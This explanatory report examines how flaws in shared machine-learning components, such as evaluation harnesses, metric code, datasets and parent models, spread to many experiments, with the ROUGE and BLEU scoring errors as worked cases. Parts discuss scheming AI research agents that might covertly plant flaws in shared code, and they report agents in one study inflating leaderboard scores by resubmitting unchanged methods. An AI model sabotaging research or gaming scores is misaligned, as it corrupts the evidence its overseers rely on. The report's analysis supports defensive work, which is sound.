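# Shared machine-learning research components where one planted flaw spreads to many experiments

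## What are shared research components, and how does a flaw in one reach many experiments?

A shared research component is a piece of code, a dataset or a setting that many machine-learning researchers reuse instead of making their own. In machine learning, programs called models get better at a task by adjusting themselves to examples. Researchers mostly run experiments in which they train a model, test it, and compare its score with that of an older method. Hardly anyone writes all the software for such a comparison. Researchers download public datasets, train with public libraries and score with public test programs. This saves months of work and makes the scores comparable, since comparing scores from different test programs means little.

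The drawback is that an error in a shared component affects everyone who uses it. A component's reach is the number or share of experiments that use it, directly or through another component. Reach alone doesn't determine how much harm an error can do. For example, a bug in a popular progress bar changes no results. This report uses "high-leverage component" for a shared component in which one small change can alter the conclusions of many experiments.

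### One experiment, start to finish

Suppose a researcher suspects that a small language model learns better if it sees easy questions before hard ones. She plans to train one model on school science questions in that order and compare it with another trained on the same questions in random order.

She starts with raw data: several thousand multiple-choice questions that another group collected and published. Preprocessing turns raw files into uniform examples by removing duplicates, stripping leftover web formatting and dropping questions with no answer. A dataset's publishers have usually done most of this already. She adds a short script, perhaps twenty lines, that puts each question into the layout her model needs.

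The next component is the data split, which divides the dataset into parts for training, tuning and testing. The test questions have to stay out of training, because a model trained on them can score well from memory. Researchers call it leakage when test information reaches training and makes scores too high. Public datasets generally come with a fixed split, and she keeps it so that her scores are comparable with published ones. If there were no fixed split, she would use a library function to divide the questions at random.

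A researcher who downloads a language model effectively has to use its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into the units the model reads. The model was trained on that tokenizer's units and would produce gibberish with another.

The researcher trains her model using a library. It contains the loop that feeds the model a batch of examples, measures its error and adjusts its internal numbers. It also contains dozens of hyperparameter defaults, the values of training settings that apply when the user chooses none. She sets four or five of these herself and leaves the rest. She also picks a seed, the number that fixes the sequence the random-number generator produces, so that she can repeat the run. At this stage she adds her code for sorting questions by difficulty, which is the only part she invented.

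She also needs a baseline, the existing method she compares the new one against. In this case, the baseline is training on shuffled questions. She can train it herself or copy its score from an earlier paper. Copying is less work, but her results then include a number from code she has never run.

Finally, she tests both models with an evaluation harness, software that runs a model on test tasks, collects its answers and scores them. The part that turns outputs into a score is the metric code. On a multiple-choice question, a model may answer "B", "(b)" or "It must be B, because metals conduct heat", and whoever wrote the metric code had to decide which of these count as correct. She borrows both the harness and the metric code, and concludes from the scores that easy-first training raises accuracy from 61% to 63%.

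So she wrote a formatting script, some sorting code, a few settings and a sentence reporting a two-point difference. That difference also depends on the parts of the experiment she didn't write.

### The code route and the results route

Suppose the harness has a flawed rule for matching answers. One way the flaw can spread is the code route, in which later researchers run the harness themselves. They may install it directly or use another program that calls it, often without knowing that it does. Each run produces a new wrong number until the maintainers fix the rule and users update.

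The error can also spread by the results route, in which a researcher never runs the harness but relies on a number or conclusion it produced. She may copy a baseline score from a paper, drop an idea because someone reported that it gave no gain, or choose which model to build on from a published ranking. Her own code may be faultless, and repairing the harness won't correct the wrong number already in print. Her result can still be contaminated, meaning that its value or conclusion differs from what it would have been without the flaw.

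A flaw that spreads by one route can go on to spread by the other. For example, a team may conclude from a wrong score that some training setting works best. If the maintainers of a library then make that setting the default, people who never read the original paper will train with it.

A contaminated result can still lead to the right conclusion. If the matching rule lowers both science-question models' scores by three points, the researcher reports 58% and 60%, and easy-first training still wins by two points. This is a two-sided flaw, which shifts the scores of all the methods being compared by about the same amount. But suppose the rule rejects only long-winded answers, and easy-first training happens to make the model long-winded. The flaw is then one-sided, meaning it shifts the scores of only some of the methods. This distorts the comparison, and she may well discard an idea that worked.

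### Silent errors, accidental and planted

The programming errors that spread to many experiments are those that give plausible results, such as an accuracy of 58% where the right answer was 61%. More obvious errors are usually fixed quickly. A program that looks for a missing file crashes and prints the line at fault, and an accuracy of 0% prompts the researcher to investigate. Small errors are hard to notice in machine learning because a model trained with slightly faulty code still learns, only less well or in a slightly different way, and nobody knows what score the correct code would have given until they run the experiment with it.

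A planted flaw is an error that someone put into a component on purpose. The faulty line can be identical to an accidental bug, so reading it often won't show whether the error was deliberate. Accidental bugs occur wherever a programmer happened to make a mistake, and many of them crash the program or change nothing. Someone planting a flaw can choose the location, size and direction of the error, and can avoid whatever the existing tests cover.

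Most of the evidence on flaws in shared research components comes from accidental bugs. No AI system is publicly known to have planted a flaw in one. Accidental bugs are good evidence of how far an error can spread and how long it can persist, but not of how often anyone would plant one. A well-chosen planted flaw would probably be harder to find than these bugs were.

AI systems can also mislead the people who rely on their research without deliberately sabotaging it. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) separate two dangers in handing safety research to AI agents. One is sabotage by a scheming agent, which they define as one that covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. The other is a body of research that looks convincing but contains systematic errors that nobody intended or caught. They set sabotage aside and argue that the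 unintended errors would be enough to make people confident in an unsafe system.

### Why AI research agents raise the question

A research agent is an AI system that writes research code, runs experiments and reports results with little supervision. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, has published unusually detailed figures on how much of its own work these agents do. Nearly all of these figures are self-reported.

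According to Anthropic's filing for a stock-market listing, Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026, the latest month with a figure (reported in Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*). This covers the whole codebase, so the share for research code alone could be higher or lower. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) adds that Anthropic does not define a "contribution" in the filing and concedes that no third party has verified several of its operating metrics.

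The filing also reports that the daily volume of code per engineer is more than 45 times the 2024 average. That doesn't imply 45 times as much research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation nonprofit METR, made this point about an earlier Anthropic figure, an eightfold rise in merged code. He still estimated that coding agents had more than doubled how much an Anthropic researcher gets done, assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree with the estimate, and he notes that Claude checked his mathematics but no second human did.

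Anthropic reports that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the underlying scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). "Leads" means AL4, where the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Anthropic found no work at AL5. Claude also did the measuring, according to a Wall Street Journal account relayed by Vlădescu (2026) in *Inteligența artificială își face urmași*. One Claude agent picked out about 15,000 research activities from internal messages and documents, another investigated how people and AI had carried them out, and a third rated the AI's part. If Claude tends to overrate its own share of a task, that bias would affect all 15,000 ratings.

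METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, provides one partial outside check. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, its main finding is that Anthropic's models have been improving at about 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI, which still largely assists human researchers, who remain in control. But Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The assessment supports the general picture of fast-growing AI involvement but doesn't confirm the 26% or the 90%.

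For shared components, the kind of work matters more than the exact percentage. According to Business Standard's summary of Anthropic's filing, Claude runs experiments, generates and processes training data, automates evaluations and safety audits, and writes and reviews code. Those tasks cover most of what the researcher with the science questions took from other people, and they also include the review. People see very little of this activity directly. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. An automated system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 a week reached a human. Anthropic built that system to catch threats and troubling behaviour, so it may miss a scoring rule that is slightly wrong. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes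 the company's warning to investors that its models could replicate flaws or errors in future models, and that these would be "difficult to detect or remediate".

Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect that errors in AI-produced research will be harder for reviewers to spot than human errors. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents also make mistakes that few people would think to look for. In one of their examples, an agent names a file `scheming_test.py`, which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Because agents share weights, training processes and data, their errors are also likely to be correlated.

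Because of this correlation, a model that writes code for many researchers is in effect a shared component, even if nobody copies any code. A hundred researchers who each write their own formatting script will make different mistakes, but if one model writes all hundred scripts, a mistake it is prone to can turn up in many of them. Bowkis and colleagues offer an argument without measurements, and they grant that many errors of current models are still relatively easy to catch.

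### A hundred and fifty methods, one scorer

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner built a research programme in which agents do nearly all of the steps above. Two of the three authors are at Anthropic or its fellows programme. The study covers ten "alignment failures", which are unwanted behaviours such as deception or sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for a training method that reduces it in a small open model.

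An agent reads a shared survey of the literature and a leaderboard of earlier attempts, proposes a method, and writes the code. An automated monitor checks the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on test data. The agent then trains the small model for about 30 minutes on a single graphics processor and submits it to a separate evaluator, which scores it on three to five safety benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The result is posted on the leaderboard and, with a snapshot of the code, on a shared forum. The agent repeats this cycle for up to 48 hours. The reported method for each failure is the best of roughly 150.

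Agents write new training code for each attempt or adapt another agent's, but the scoring code stays the same. A flaw in the scoring code would therefore affect all 150 attempts, and the agents would go on to develop whatever the flaw rewarded. Chen and colleagues validated the benchmarks before admitting them and kept the evaluator separate so that agents could not game it. That separation protects the scorer from tampering but does not correct an error that was there from the start.

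The results route runs through the same set-up. For each benchmark $b$, the evaluator computes what share of the possible improvement a method achieved:

$$\text{closed}(b)=\frac{\text{score}_b-\text{baseline}_b}{\text{optimum}_b-\text{baseline}_b}$$

The optimum is 1, and the baseline is the measured score of the untrained model. A method's overall score is the geometric mean of these $n$ shares (the $n$th root of their product). Every method's score therefore depends on the same baselines. The invented example below has two benchmarks, each with a true baseline of 0.40, and shows the effect of misreading the first baseline as 0.30.

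| Method | Score on benchmark 1 | Score on benchmark 2 | Overall, correct baselines | Overall, one wrong baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| B | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

B beats A when the baselines are correct, but one wrong baseline puts A ahead. The agents would then build on A, the weaker method, even though nothing crashed and all four test scores are right.

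The agents build on each other's results. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum where the agents shared results, in a run on sycophancy, the agents achieved 17.1% of the possible improvement, down from 23.3%. Chen and colleagues ran each condition only once and call the result suggestive. If the drop is real, sharing speeds up the search, and a wrong result would spread through the same forum.

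A mild version of this has already happened. The authors confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping that random variation would raise its score, and one of these re-runs reached the top three of its leaderboard. In all 39 cases, the agents were inflating their own scores rather than planting a flaw in a shared component. The authors say these agents were not trying hard to evade detection.

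Chen and colleagues guarded against methods that succeed only on the benchmarks the agents were optimising. They tested the leading methods on a benchmark the agents never saw, and the top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. They also used Petri, an auditing tool that uses simulated conversations to bring out bad behaviour, and the selected methods did better than the untrained model in almost every comparison. A flaw confined to one benchmark's scoring rule would probably not have produced both results, but an error in something common to all the tests, such as the way the untrained model was set up for comparison, could have gone undetected in all of them.

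## How can the damage from one flaw be estimated?

Four numbers give a rough estimate of the damage:

$$\text{contaminated conclusions} = E \times s \times T \times c$$

Here $E$ is the number of experiments researchers run each month, $s$ is the component's reach as a share of those experiments, $T$ is the number of months before someone finds the flaw, and $c$ is the share of affected experiments whose conclusion the flaw changes.

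In an invented example, researchers in one field run 10,000 experiments a month, each with one conclusion. Component A is a data-loading library that most of the experiments use. Component B is the scoring script for a specialised benchmark.

| Component | Share using it | Months to discovery | Experiments affected | Share of conclusions changed | Contaminated conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
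| A | 60% | 6 | 36,000 | 2% | 720 |
| B | 2% | 24 | 4,800 | 40% | 1,920 |

A's flaw touches 7.5 times as many experiments as B's, but B's flaw changes well over twice as many conclusions. This order could easily change, because A would match B if its flaw changed 5.3% of conclusions rather than 2%, and both percentages are guesses until someone reruns the experiments. Download and citation counts give some idea of $s$, but researchers can learn $c$ only by repeating a sample of experiments with a corrected component.

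The estimate also tends to be too low, partly because it leaves out the results route. Suppose each contaminated conclusion contaminates $r$ later ones on average, and each of those contaminates $r$ more. If $r$ is below 1, the total damage is the direct damage divided by $1-r$. With $r=0.2$, B's estimate rises from 1,920 to 2,400.

The formula also covers only the time up to the day of discovery, when many users still have the flawed version. *Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) describes how this happens in npm, the public registry where JavaScript programmers download each other's code. Developers can use a lock file to specify the exact versions of the packages a project needs, so that every machine installs the same code. But a corrected version then doesn't reach the project until somebody regenerates the lock file.

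### How a flaw changes a conclusion

The share $c$ depends on how large the error is compared with the usual gap between methods, and on whether the flaw is one-sided. When a researcher compares a new method with an old one, she measures

$$\text{measured gap} = \text{true gap} + (\text{error in new score} - \text{error in old score})$$

A flaw that shifts only one method's score changes the measured gap between the methods by its full error, whereas the errors nearly cancel if the flaw shifts both scores by about the same amount. Suppose the old method's true score is 70.0 and the new one's is 71.5.

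| Flaw | Old method | New method | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0 | 71.5 | +1.5 |
| Two-sided: both lose 3 points | 67.0 | 68.5 | +1.5 |
| One-sided: only the new method loses 3 points | 70.0 | 68.5 | −1.5 |
| One-sided: only the old method loses 3 points | 67.0 | 71.5 | +4.5 |

If only the new method loses points, the result reverses. If only the old method loses them, the researcher picks the right winner but reports a margin three times the real one, which matters to anyone deciding whether the new method is worth its extra cost. A bug in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, similarly weakened only the baseline, which made newer methods look better by comparison.

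Two-sided flaws can still do harm. If a company requires 70% on a test before releasing a model, the new method fails at 68.5% when it should have passed. A two-sided flaw can also become one-sided if the two scores come from different places. For example, if the researcher copies the old method's 70.0% from a paper that predates the flaw and tests only the new method herself, she gets 68.5% for the new method and reaches the same wrong conclusion as if the flaw had affected only that method.

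### Why repeating the experiment doesn't help

Researchers run an experiment several times with different seeds and average the scores to reduce random error, which raises some scores and lowers others. Averaging does not reduce an error that every run shares.

Each measurement is the truth, plus a shared bias $b$, plus a random error with standard deviation $\sigma$. Averaging $n$ runs divides the variance of the random part by $n$ and leaves $b$ as it was. The root-mean-square error, a measure of how far the average typically lies from the truth, is therefore

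$$\sqrt{b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}}$$

With a random error of 2 points and a shared bias of 1 point, this gives:

| Runs | Root-mean-square error | How often the usual 95% interval contains the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.24 | 92% |
| 4 | 1.41 | 83% |
| 25 | 1.08 | 29% |
| 100 | 1.02 | 0.1% |

The error never falls below 1, however many runs the researcher does. The last column assumes that errors are normally distributed and that she knows the size of the random error but not that there is a bias. As she adds runs, her interval shrinks around the wrong value. After a hundred runs her estimate is closer to the truth than after one, but she is also nearly certain of a value that is wrong.

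Asking several models doesn't necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If 15 voters were independent and each right 80% of the time, a majority would be right on more than 99% of questions.

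Some of the gap between the vote and the best model may come from giving weaker models an equal vote. The paper attributes the agreement to shared misconceptions, often about an attractive wrong option. Errors in the benchmark's answer key could produce a similar pattern, because good models would then agree on a correct answer that the key marks as wrong.

### How many experiments depend on the same components?

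Finding $s$ for a real component is hard because public registries and catalogues count packages, papers and models rather than experiments. But studies of all three show that reuse is heavily concentrated.

For code, Zimmermann and colleagues mapped 676,539 npm packages and about 4.5 million links between them, up to April 2018. The average package directly required 2.8 others. Those required more in turn, so installing the average package meant trusting about 80 packages. Each of the five packages with the widest reach had between 134,774 and 166,086 others depending on it, or 20% to 25% of the registry. Twenty maintainers together could affect more than half of the registry.

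The study's figure for a package's average reach, about 230, looks doubtful. By the study's own definitions, it should equal the average number of trusted packages, about 80, since both averages count the same pairs of packages. The figures for the top five packages don't depend on either average.

Attackers have planted malicious code in npm packages that did not have the widest reach. In 2018, someone persuaded the maintainer of one such package, event-stream, to hand over publishing rights. Event-stream reached 5,466 other packages, under 1% of the registry, and Zimmermann and colleagues counted 1,165 packages with at least as much reach.

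In the same year, an attacker used a stolen account to compromise eslint-scope, part of a tool that programmers run while writing code. The study's ordinary measure of reach ignores such tools because installing the finished package doesn't install them. With them included, eslint-scope reached more than 100,000 packages. Similarly, many researchers may run an evaluation harness on a model, but the model works without it, so a count of the model's dependencies could easily miss the harness.

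Machine-learning researchers mostly write Python, so npm's percentages don't carry over directly. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025), a smaller study, covers the code repositories of 52 large language models. Only 11% of the packages in them appear more than ten times. As in npm, a few packages are widely shared and most are used by few projects.

Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, studied datasets. Their data came from Papers With Code, a catalogue that volunteers and automatic searches filled in, as it stood in June 2021. For 133 research tasks, such as image generation, they counted how often papers used each dataset, and they summarised the inequality with the Gini coefficient:

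$$G=\frac{\sum_i\sum_j |x_i-x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}$$

In this formula, $x_i$ is the number of uses of dataset $i$, $n$ is the number of datasets and $\bar{x}$ is the average number of uses per dataset. A value of 0 means papers use all the datasets equally, and a value near 1 means nearly all papers use the same one. Koch and colleagues multiplied the result by $n/(n-1)$ to correct for small samples.

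By 2020 the median task had a Gini of 0.60. A task with five datasets would have that value if papers used one of them 68 times and the other four 8 times each. After allowing for the size and age of each task, the researchers estimated that concentration, as measured by the Gini, rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020, with a weaker and less certain trend in language tasks.

Researchers also reuse datasets across tasks. In more than half of the tasks, papers used datasets made for another task at least 57.8% of the time. Only 7.49% of image-generation papers tested their methods on data made for image generation. An error in a popular dataset can therefore affect research on tasks the dataset wasn't made for. Koch and colleagues also traced more than half of 43,140 dataset uses to datasets from twelve institutions.

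*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) draws on the same catalogue and gives a simpler measure. The most popular 10% of language datasets appeared in as many papers as the other 90%. In computer vision, the top 5% appeared in as many papers as the other 95%. Both studies predate most of today's work on language models, so the concentration may have changed.

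Models are shared components too, because researchers often fine-tune an existing model (train it further) instead of starting from nothing. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository, and found 191,072 logged fine-tuning links. Some lines of descent run to nearly 40 generations, but lines that long are rare. The paper's counts imply that about one fine-tuned model in five has a logged grandparent and one in seventeen a great-grandparent. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), only 7% of model downloads are of models two or more rounds of derivation from the original.

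The families are very wide, however. Laufer and colleagues counted about 120 million pairs of models with the same parent, or roughly 1,250 siblings for the average fine-tuned model. A few very popular parents must account for most of these pairs. An error in one of those parents could affect thousands of models in a single step.

People who use the descendants may not find out. Laufer and colleagues found that a child's model card, the page describing the model, is on average about half as long as its parent's. The cards of about 30% of derivative models contain a phrase such as "automatically generated". In *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025) traced what 3,859 applications depended on. They could read the libraries from standard dependency files, but for models and datasets they had to rely largely on what the uploader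 had written.

Models can also depend on one another in ways other than fine-tuning. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) traced the ancestry of four well-documented language-model releases and found 1,060 dependencies, in chains of up to eight steps. It calls a dependency direct if it affects the model's training, for example by generating or filtering the training data. An indirect dependency, such as a model that scores test answers, guides the developers' decisions but is not used in training.

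Olmo 3, an open language model, depends on another model, Qwen3 32B, which helped generate Olmo 3's preference data (examples of better and worse answers) and judged its answers during reinforcement learning. A systematic error in Qwen3 32B could therefore have influenced Olmo 3 at both stages. In several cases, the researchers found a dependency that the model's developers hadn't known about.

None of these studies covers private laboratory code. Zimmermann and colleagues studied a public registry, and Koch and colleagues studied published papers. Laufer and colleagues counted only relationships logged on Hugging Face, which leaves out closed models. Adhikesaven and colleagues used official public documents and call their result a lower bound. *Model Maps* (2026) includes closed-weight models, whose developers keep the trained numbers private, and also counts dependencies at the benchmark-evaluation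 stage. However, it can show only what somebody has disclosed.

Inside a single company, $s$ could well be higher than any of these figures. In the research programme that Chen and colleagues built for Claude agents, all the attempts at a given alignment failure went through the same evaluator, so $s$ was 100%. But a company can correct its own code for everyone at once, which the maintainers of a public library can't do.

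### Correlated evidence in a safety assessment

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute consider how shared errors would affect the decision to deploy a new AI system. They imagine a company that uses each generation of agents to study the safety of the next. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming. Researchers can't safely release an agent that might be dangerous just to see what it does, so they instead test behavior such as its honesty in artificial situations and combine the results.

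The combining step can go wrong even without sabotage and even if every paper is correct within its stated uncertainty. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that each give some evidence that the next agent isn't scheming. The risk looks low if the papers are treated as independent, but it is much higher if they all assume the same possibly false theory of how AI agents behave.

They give no figures, but an invented example shows how large the effect can be. It starts with a 50% chance that the agent is scheming. Each paper always gives a reassuring result if the agent is innocent, and does so half the time if it is scheming. Ten independent reassuring papers bring the probability of scheming down to 0.1%. If there is also a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, and a false theory would make every paper reassuring whether or not the agent is scheming, the same ten results leave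 a 9% probability of scheming. With ten more reassuring papers, the first probability falls to about one in a million, while the second stays at 9%, the same floor as in the table of repeated runs.

A careful assessor has to know about a shared assumption before she can model it. Two papers that use the same technique are easy to spot, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of papers can be dependent as a whole even when no two of them are correlated. To get around this, an agent could select a few key papers, which are easier to combine. The assessment would then depend on the agent's judgement about which papers matter.

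They also expect agents to start devising their own measures of safety. A flaw in such a measure would spread to all later research that tries to improve on it, making the measure a high-leverage component.

In most sciences, later work eventually exposes such mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety researchers can't rely on this, because a company might deploy a dangerous system before anyone noticed the error. This is probably the most disputable step in the argument, since developers do learn from the failures of weaker systems. Bowkis and colleagues accept that researchers can test their methods on weaker models, but doubt that the methods will still work on systems more capable than people.

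### Are AI errors more correlated than human ones?

Part of the argument depends on a claim by Bowkis and colleagues that the agents' common origins "may" make AI outputs more correlated than human ones. There is good evidence that AI errors are correlated, but much less evidence that they are more correlated than human errors.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares pairs of models on the questions that both got wrong, using three sets of results that cover 349, 71 and 20 models. Models often gave the same wrong answer, and more accurate models did so more often. Some of this agreement is unsurprising because some of the models are related. Two of Meta's Llama models, one of which extends a language-only relative of the other, gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions that both missed.

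A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which made up about 22% of the test. The two have no publicly stated connection, but a match this close looks more like the result of an undisclosed common origin, or a mistake in the records, than a coincidence.

These results don't include a human comparison, and people also make the same mistakes as each other. A tempting wrong answer on a law exam presumably tempts law students too. Human researchers chose the same few benchmarks, which produced the dataset concentration that Koch and colleagues measured.

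Multiple-choice tests are an imperfect guide to research. With three wrong options, two people guessing among them would match a third of the time, whereas research code can go wrong in countless ways. The tests may therefore overstate how correlated research errors are. But most of these comparisons are between different models, and a company may run thousands of copies of a single model, whose errors are probably more alike. A fair test would give the same research tasks to people from separate laboratories and to separate copies of an agent, then compare how often two wrong results match in each group.

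The answer matters even though correlation alone doesn't change the expected damage. If each of the hundred researchers writing formatting scripts has an independent 5% chance of making a certain mistake, five scripts will be wrong on average, and they will stand out because they disagree with the rest. If one model writes all the scripts, with a 5% chance that every one contains the mistake, the expected number of wrong scripts is still five, but the actual number will be either zero or a hundred. If it is a hundred, the scripts will all agree, so comparing them won't reveal the mistake.

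## What happens when evaluation harnesses or metric code are wrong?

The same metric code scores every method in a comparison, so an error in it can change a finding even when the data, training and models are sound. The best-documented case concerns ROUGE, a metric researchers have used for about twenty years, mainly to score computer-written summaries. In *Rogue Scores*, Grusky (2023) reviewed 2,834 papers that computed ROUGE scores and estimated that more than 2,000 of them had used faulty scoring software.

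### What ROUGE measures

ROUGE measures how much a machine-written text overlaps with a human-written reference. If the reference is "the storm closed two schools" and a model writes "the storm closed schools in town", four words match. Recall is the share of the reference's words that the model reproduced, here 4 out of 5. Precision is the share of the model's words that occur in the reference, here 4 out of 6. Researchers usually combine the two into an F1 score, $2PR/(P+R)$, which is 0.73 here.

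That version is called ROUGE-1. ROUGE-2 does the same with pairs of neighbouring words and gives 0.44 for this example. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, and gives 0.73 again. Papers usually report these scores multiplied by 100.

Even this simple count requires the programmer to decide whether "school" matches "schools" (it does if the program first reduces words to their stems), whether words like "the" count, and where sentences end, which affects ROUGE-L. The original program, ROUGE-1.5.5, is an old Perl script, but most machine-learning researchers write Python. Programmers have therefore written wrappers that run the original program from Python and reimplementations that redo the calculation from scratch, both of which can introduce errors.

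### Seventeen packages against the original

Grusky searched 110,689 machine-learning papers for the word "rouge", then checked the matches by hand to find the papers that had computed scores themselves. Grusky also reviewed 831 codebases released with papers, reading the code without running it because nearly all of it lacked installation instructions.

Grusky compared the scores that 17 packages and the original program gave to the same 13,000 or so outputs. The outputs came from Lead-3, which summarises a news article by copying its first three sentences. A correct package should match the original every time, but only one of the 17 was free of scoring errors.

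Some errors were large. One popular wrapper treated each letter as a word. Any two English texts share most of their letters, so Lead-3's ROUGE-1 score rose from 40.34 to 73.89, while the best real model in Grusky's comparison scored 47.78. Grusky jokingly presented the result as a new state-of-the-art system, and pointed out that peer-reviewed papers had used the same package with the same parameters. A package from Google stemmed words incorrectly. It also left the random seed unset when resampling the outputs to estimate uncertainty, so it could give different results for the same texts.

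Only 35% of the papers named the package they had used, and 76% of the package citations were to faulty software. That made 755 papers. Grusky's estimate scales this up to all the papers:

$$\frac{755}{0.35}\approx 2{,}157$$

The estimate of 2,157 could be far off because it assumes that papers naming no package used faulty ones as often as papers that named one. If none of the papers that named no package used a faulty one, the total is 755, which is still over a quarter of the papers. If all of them did, it is about 2,600.

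The estimate leaves out the results route, because Grusky excluded papers that only copied ROUGE scores from elsewhere. It also assumes that everyone who ran the original program directly ran it correctly. But it counts a paper as affected however small the package's error was. Grusky also tested only the versions current in January 2023, on English news. The estimate therefore measures how many papers used faulty code, and gives little information about $c$, the share of conclusions that changed.

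### The constant that should have been 1.0

One of these errors reached hundreds of papers through a single number. A ROUGE package developed at Microsoft is the most popular one for scoring image captions, and researchers also use it for reading comprehension and general text generation. It calculates a weighted version of the F-score:

$$F_\beta=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2P+R}$$

With $\beta=1$, precision and recall count equally and the formula reduces to F1. The Microsoft package sets $\beta=1.2$, which gives recall more weight.

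Grusky found no research reason for that choice and traced it through the package's version history. The original program has a setting, `-p 0.5`, that weights precision and recall equally, and another, `-w 1.2`, for a different metric called ROUGE-W. The package's author apparently confused the two. The wrong value would have seemed to have an expert's approval, because a comment above the line says the author had "updated the value below based on discussion with Hovey", a researcher whom the same file credits with describing the metric.

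Grusky reports that the error inflates scores, but does not measure whether it changes rankings. The formula shows when it could. If a caption's precision and recall are equal, $\beta$ makes no difference. If recall is higher than precision, the wrong constant raises the score, and if recall is lower, it reduces the score. The flaw is therefore close to two-sided when the systems being compared write captions of similar length, and one-sided when one of them is wordier. In this invented example, system A writes short captions and system B longer ones:

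| System | Precision | Recall | Score with β = 1.0 | Score with β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 45 | 51.4 | 50.1 |
| B | 46 | 57 | 50.9 | 51.9 |

A wins by half a point with the right constant and loses by 1.8 points with the wrong one. Reversals like this happen only when two systems have similar scores and clearly different styles, so they are probably a minority of cases. Most captioning papers also report other metrics, which would limit the harm from a reversal in ROUGE alone. The safest reading is that the constant shifted scores in hundreds of papers and changed how systems ranked in an unknown number of them.

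### Settings against the gaps between models

Even correct software can give misleading comparisons if two papers use different settings. Grusky scored Lead-3 under nine variations, such as stemming, removing common words, splitting sentences differently and cutting summaries to a fixed length, and concluded that such differences make many published results incomparable. The published scores of five leading summarisation models show how little room there is for them:

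| Model | Published ROUGE-1 | Stemming |
|---|---|---|
| T5 | 43.52 | No |
| BART | 44.16 | No |
| PEGASUS | 44.17 | Yes |
| SimCLS | 46.67 | Yes |
| BRIO | 47.78 | Yes |

PEGASUS leads BART by 0.01 points, but only PEGASUS was scored with stemming. Correctly coded stemming can add matching words but never removes any, so BART would score at least as high with it and would probably overtake PEGASUS. The wrong $\beta$ could matter as much. For a summary with a precision of 30 and a recall of 50, it adds 1.8 points, more than the 1.11 points between the top two models. According to Grusky, all five models also appear to have been scored with packages that contain errors.

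A careful reader also can't simply rerun BART's evaluation. The package its developers seem to have used added stemming as an option in October 2019 and turned it on by default in August 2020. Anyone who installs it now and accepts the defaults will get a different score.

### One name, several calculations: BLEU, FID and MMLU

Machine translation has had a similar problem with BLEU, its main metric. BLEU counts how many of a translation's one- to four-word sequences also occur in a human translation, and penalises translations that are too short. A program must first split the text into words, treating "rich-text", for instance, as either one word or two.

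In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, Post (2018) scored one system's translations in twelve language directions, changing only how the scoring program prepared the text. The scores for a single direction varied by 0.5 to 1.8 points, which is more than many papers report as an improvement. German-to-English, for example, scored 31.2 with a common tool and 33.0 with the official script of the field's annual competition. Replacing rare words with a placeholder in the human translation as well as the machine's, which is easy to do by accident, raised the English-to-Finnish score from 22.2 to 25.4. Post noticed the problem partly because an early version of his own workflow had shifted his scores by half a point.

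Post could not tell which settings the researchers had used in four of seven well-cited papers, including the one that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. He released sacreBLEU, a tool that downloads the human translations itself, prepares the text in a standard way and prints the version and settings. *TensorBLEU* (2025) describes it as the gold standard for published scores. It helps only with papers that use it, and scores from before 2018 remain hard to compare.

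In image generation the trouble came from shrinking pictures. The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, passes real and generated images through a neural network and compares the averages $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of the features it extracts:

$$\text{FID}=\lVert\mu-\hat\mu\rVert^2+\text{Tr}\left(\Sigma+\hat\Sigma-2(\Sigma\hat\Sigma)^{1/2}\right)$$

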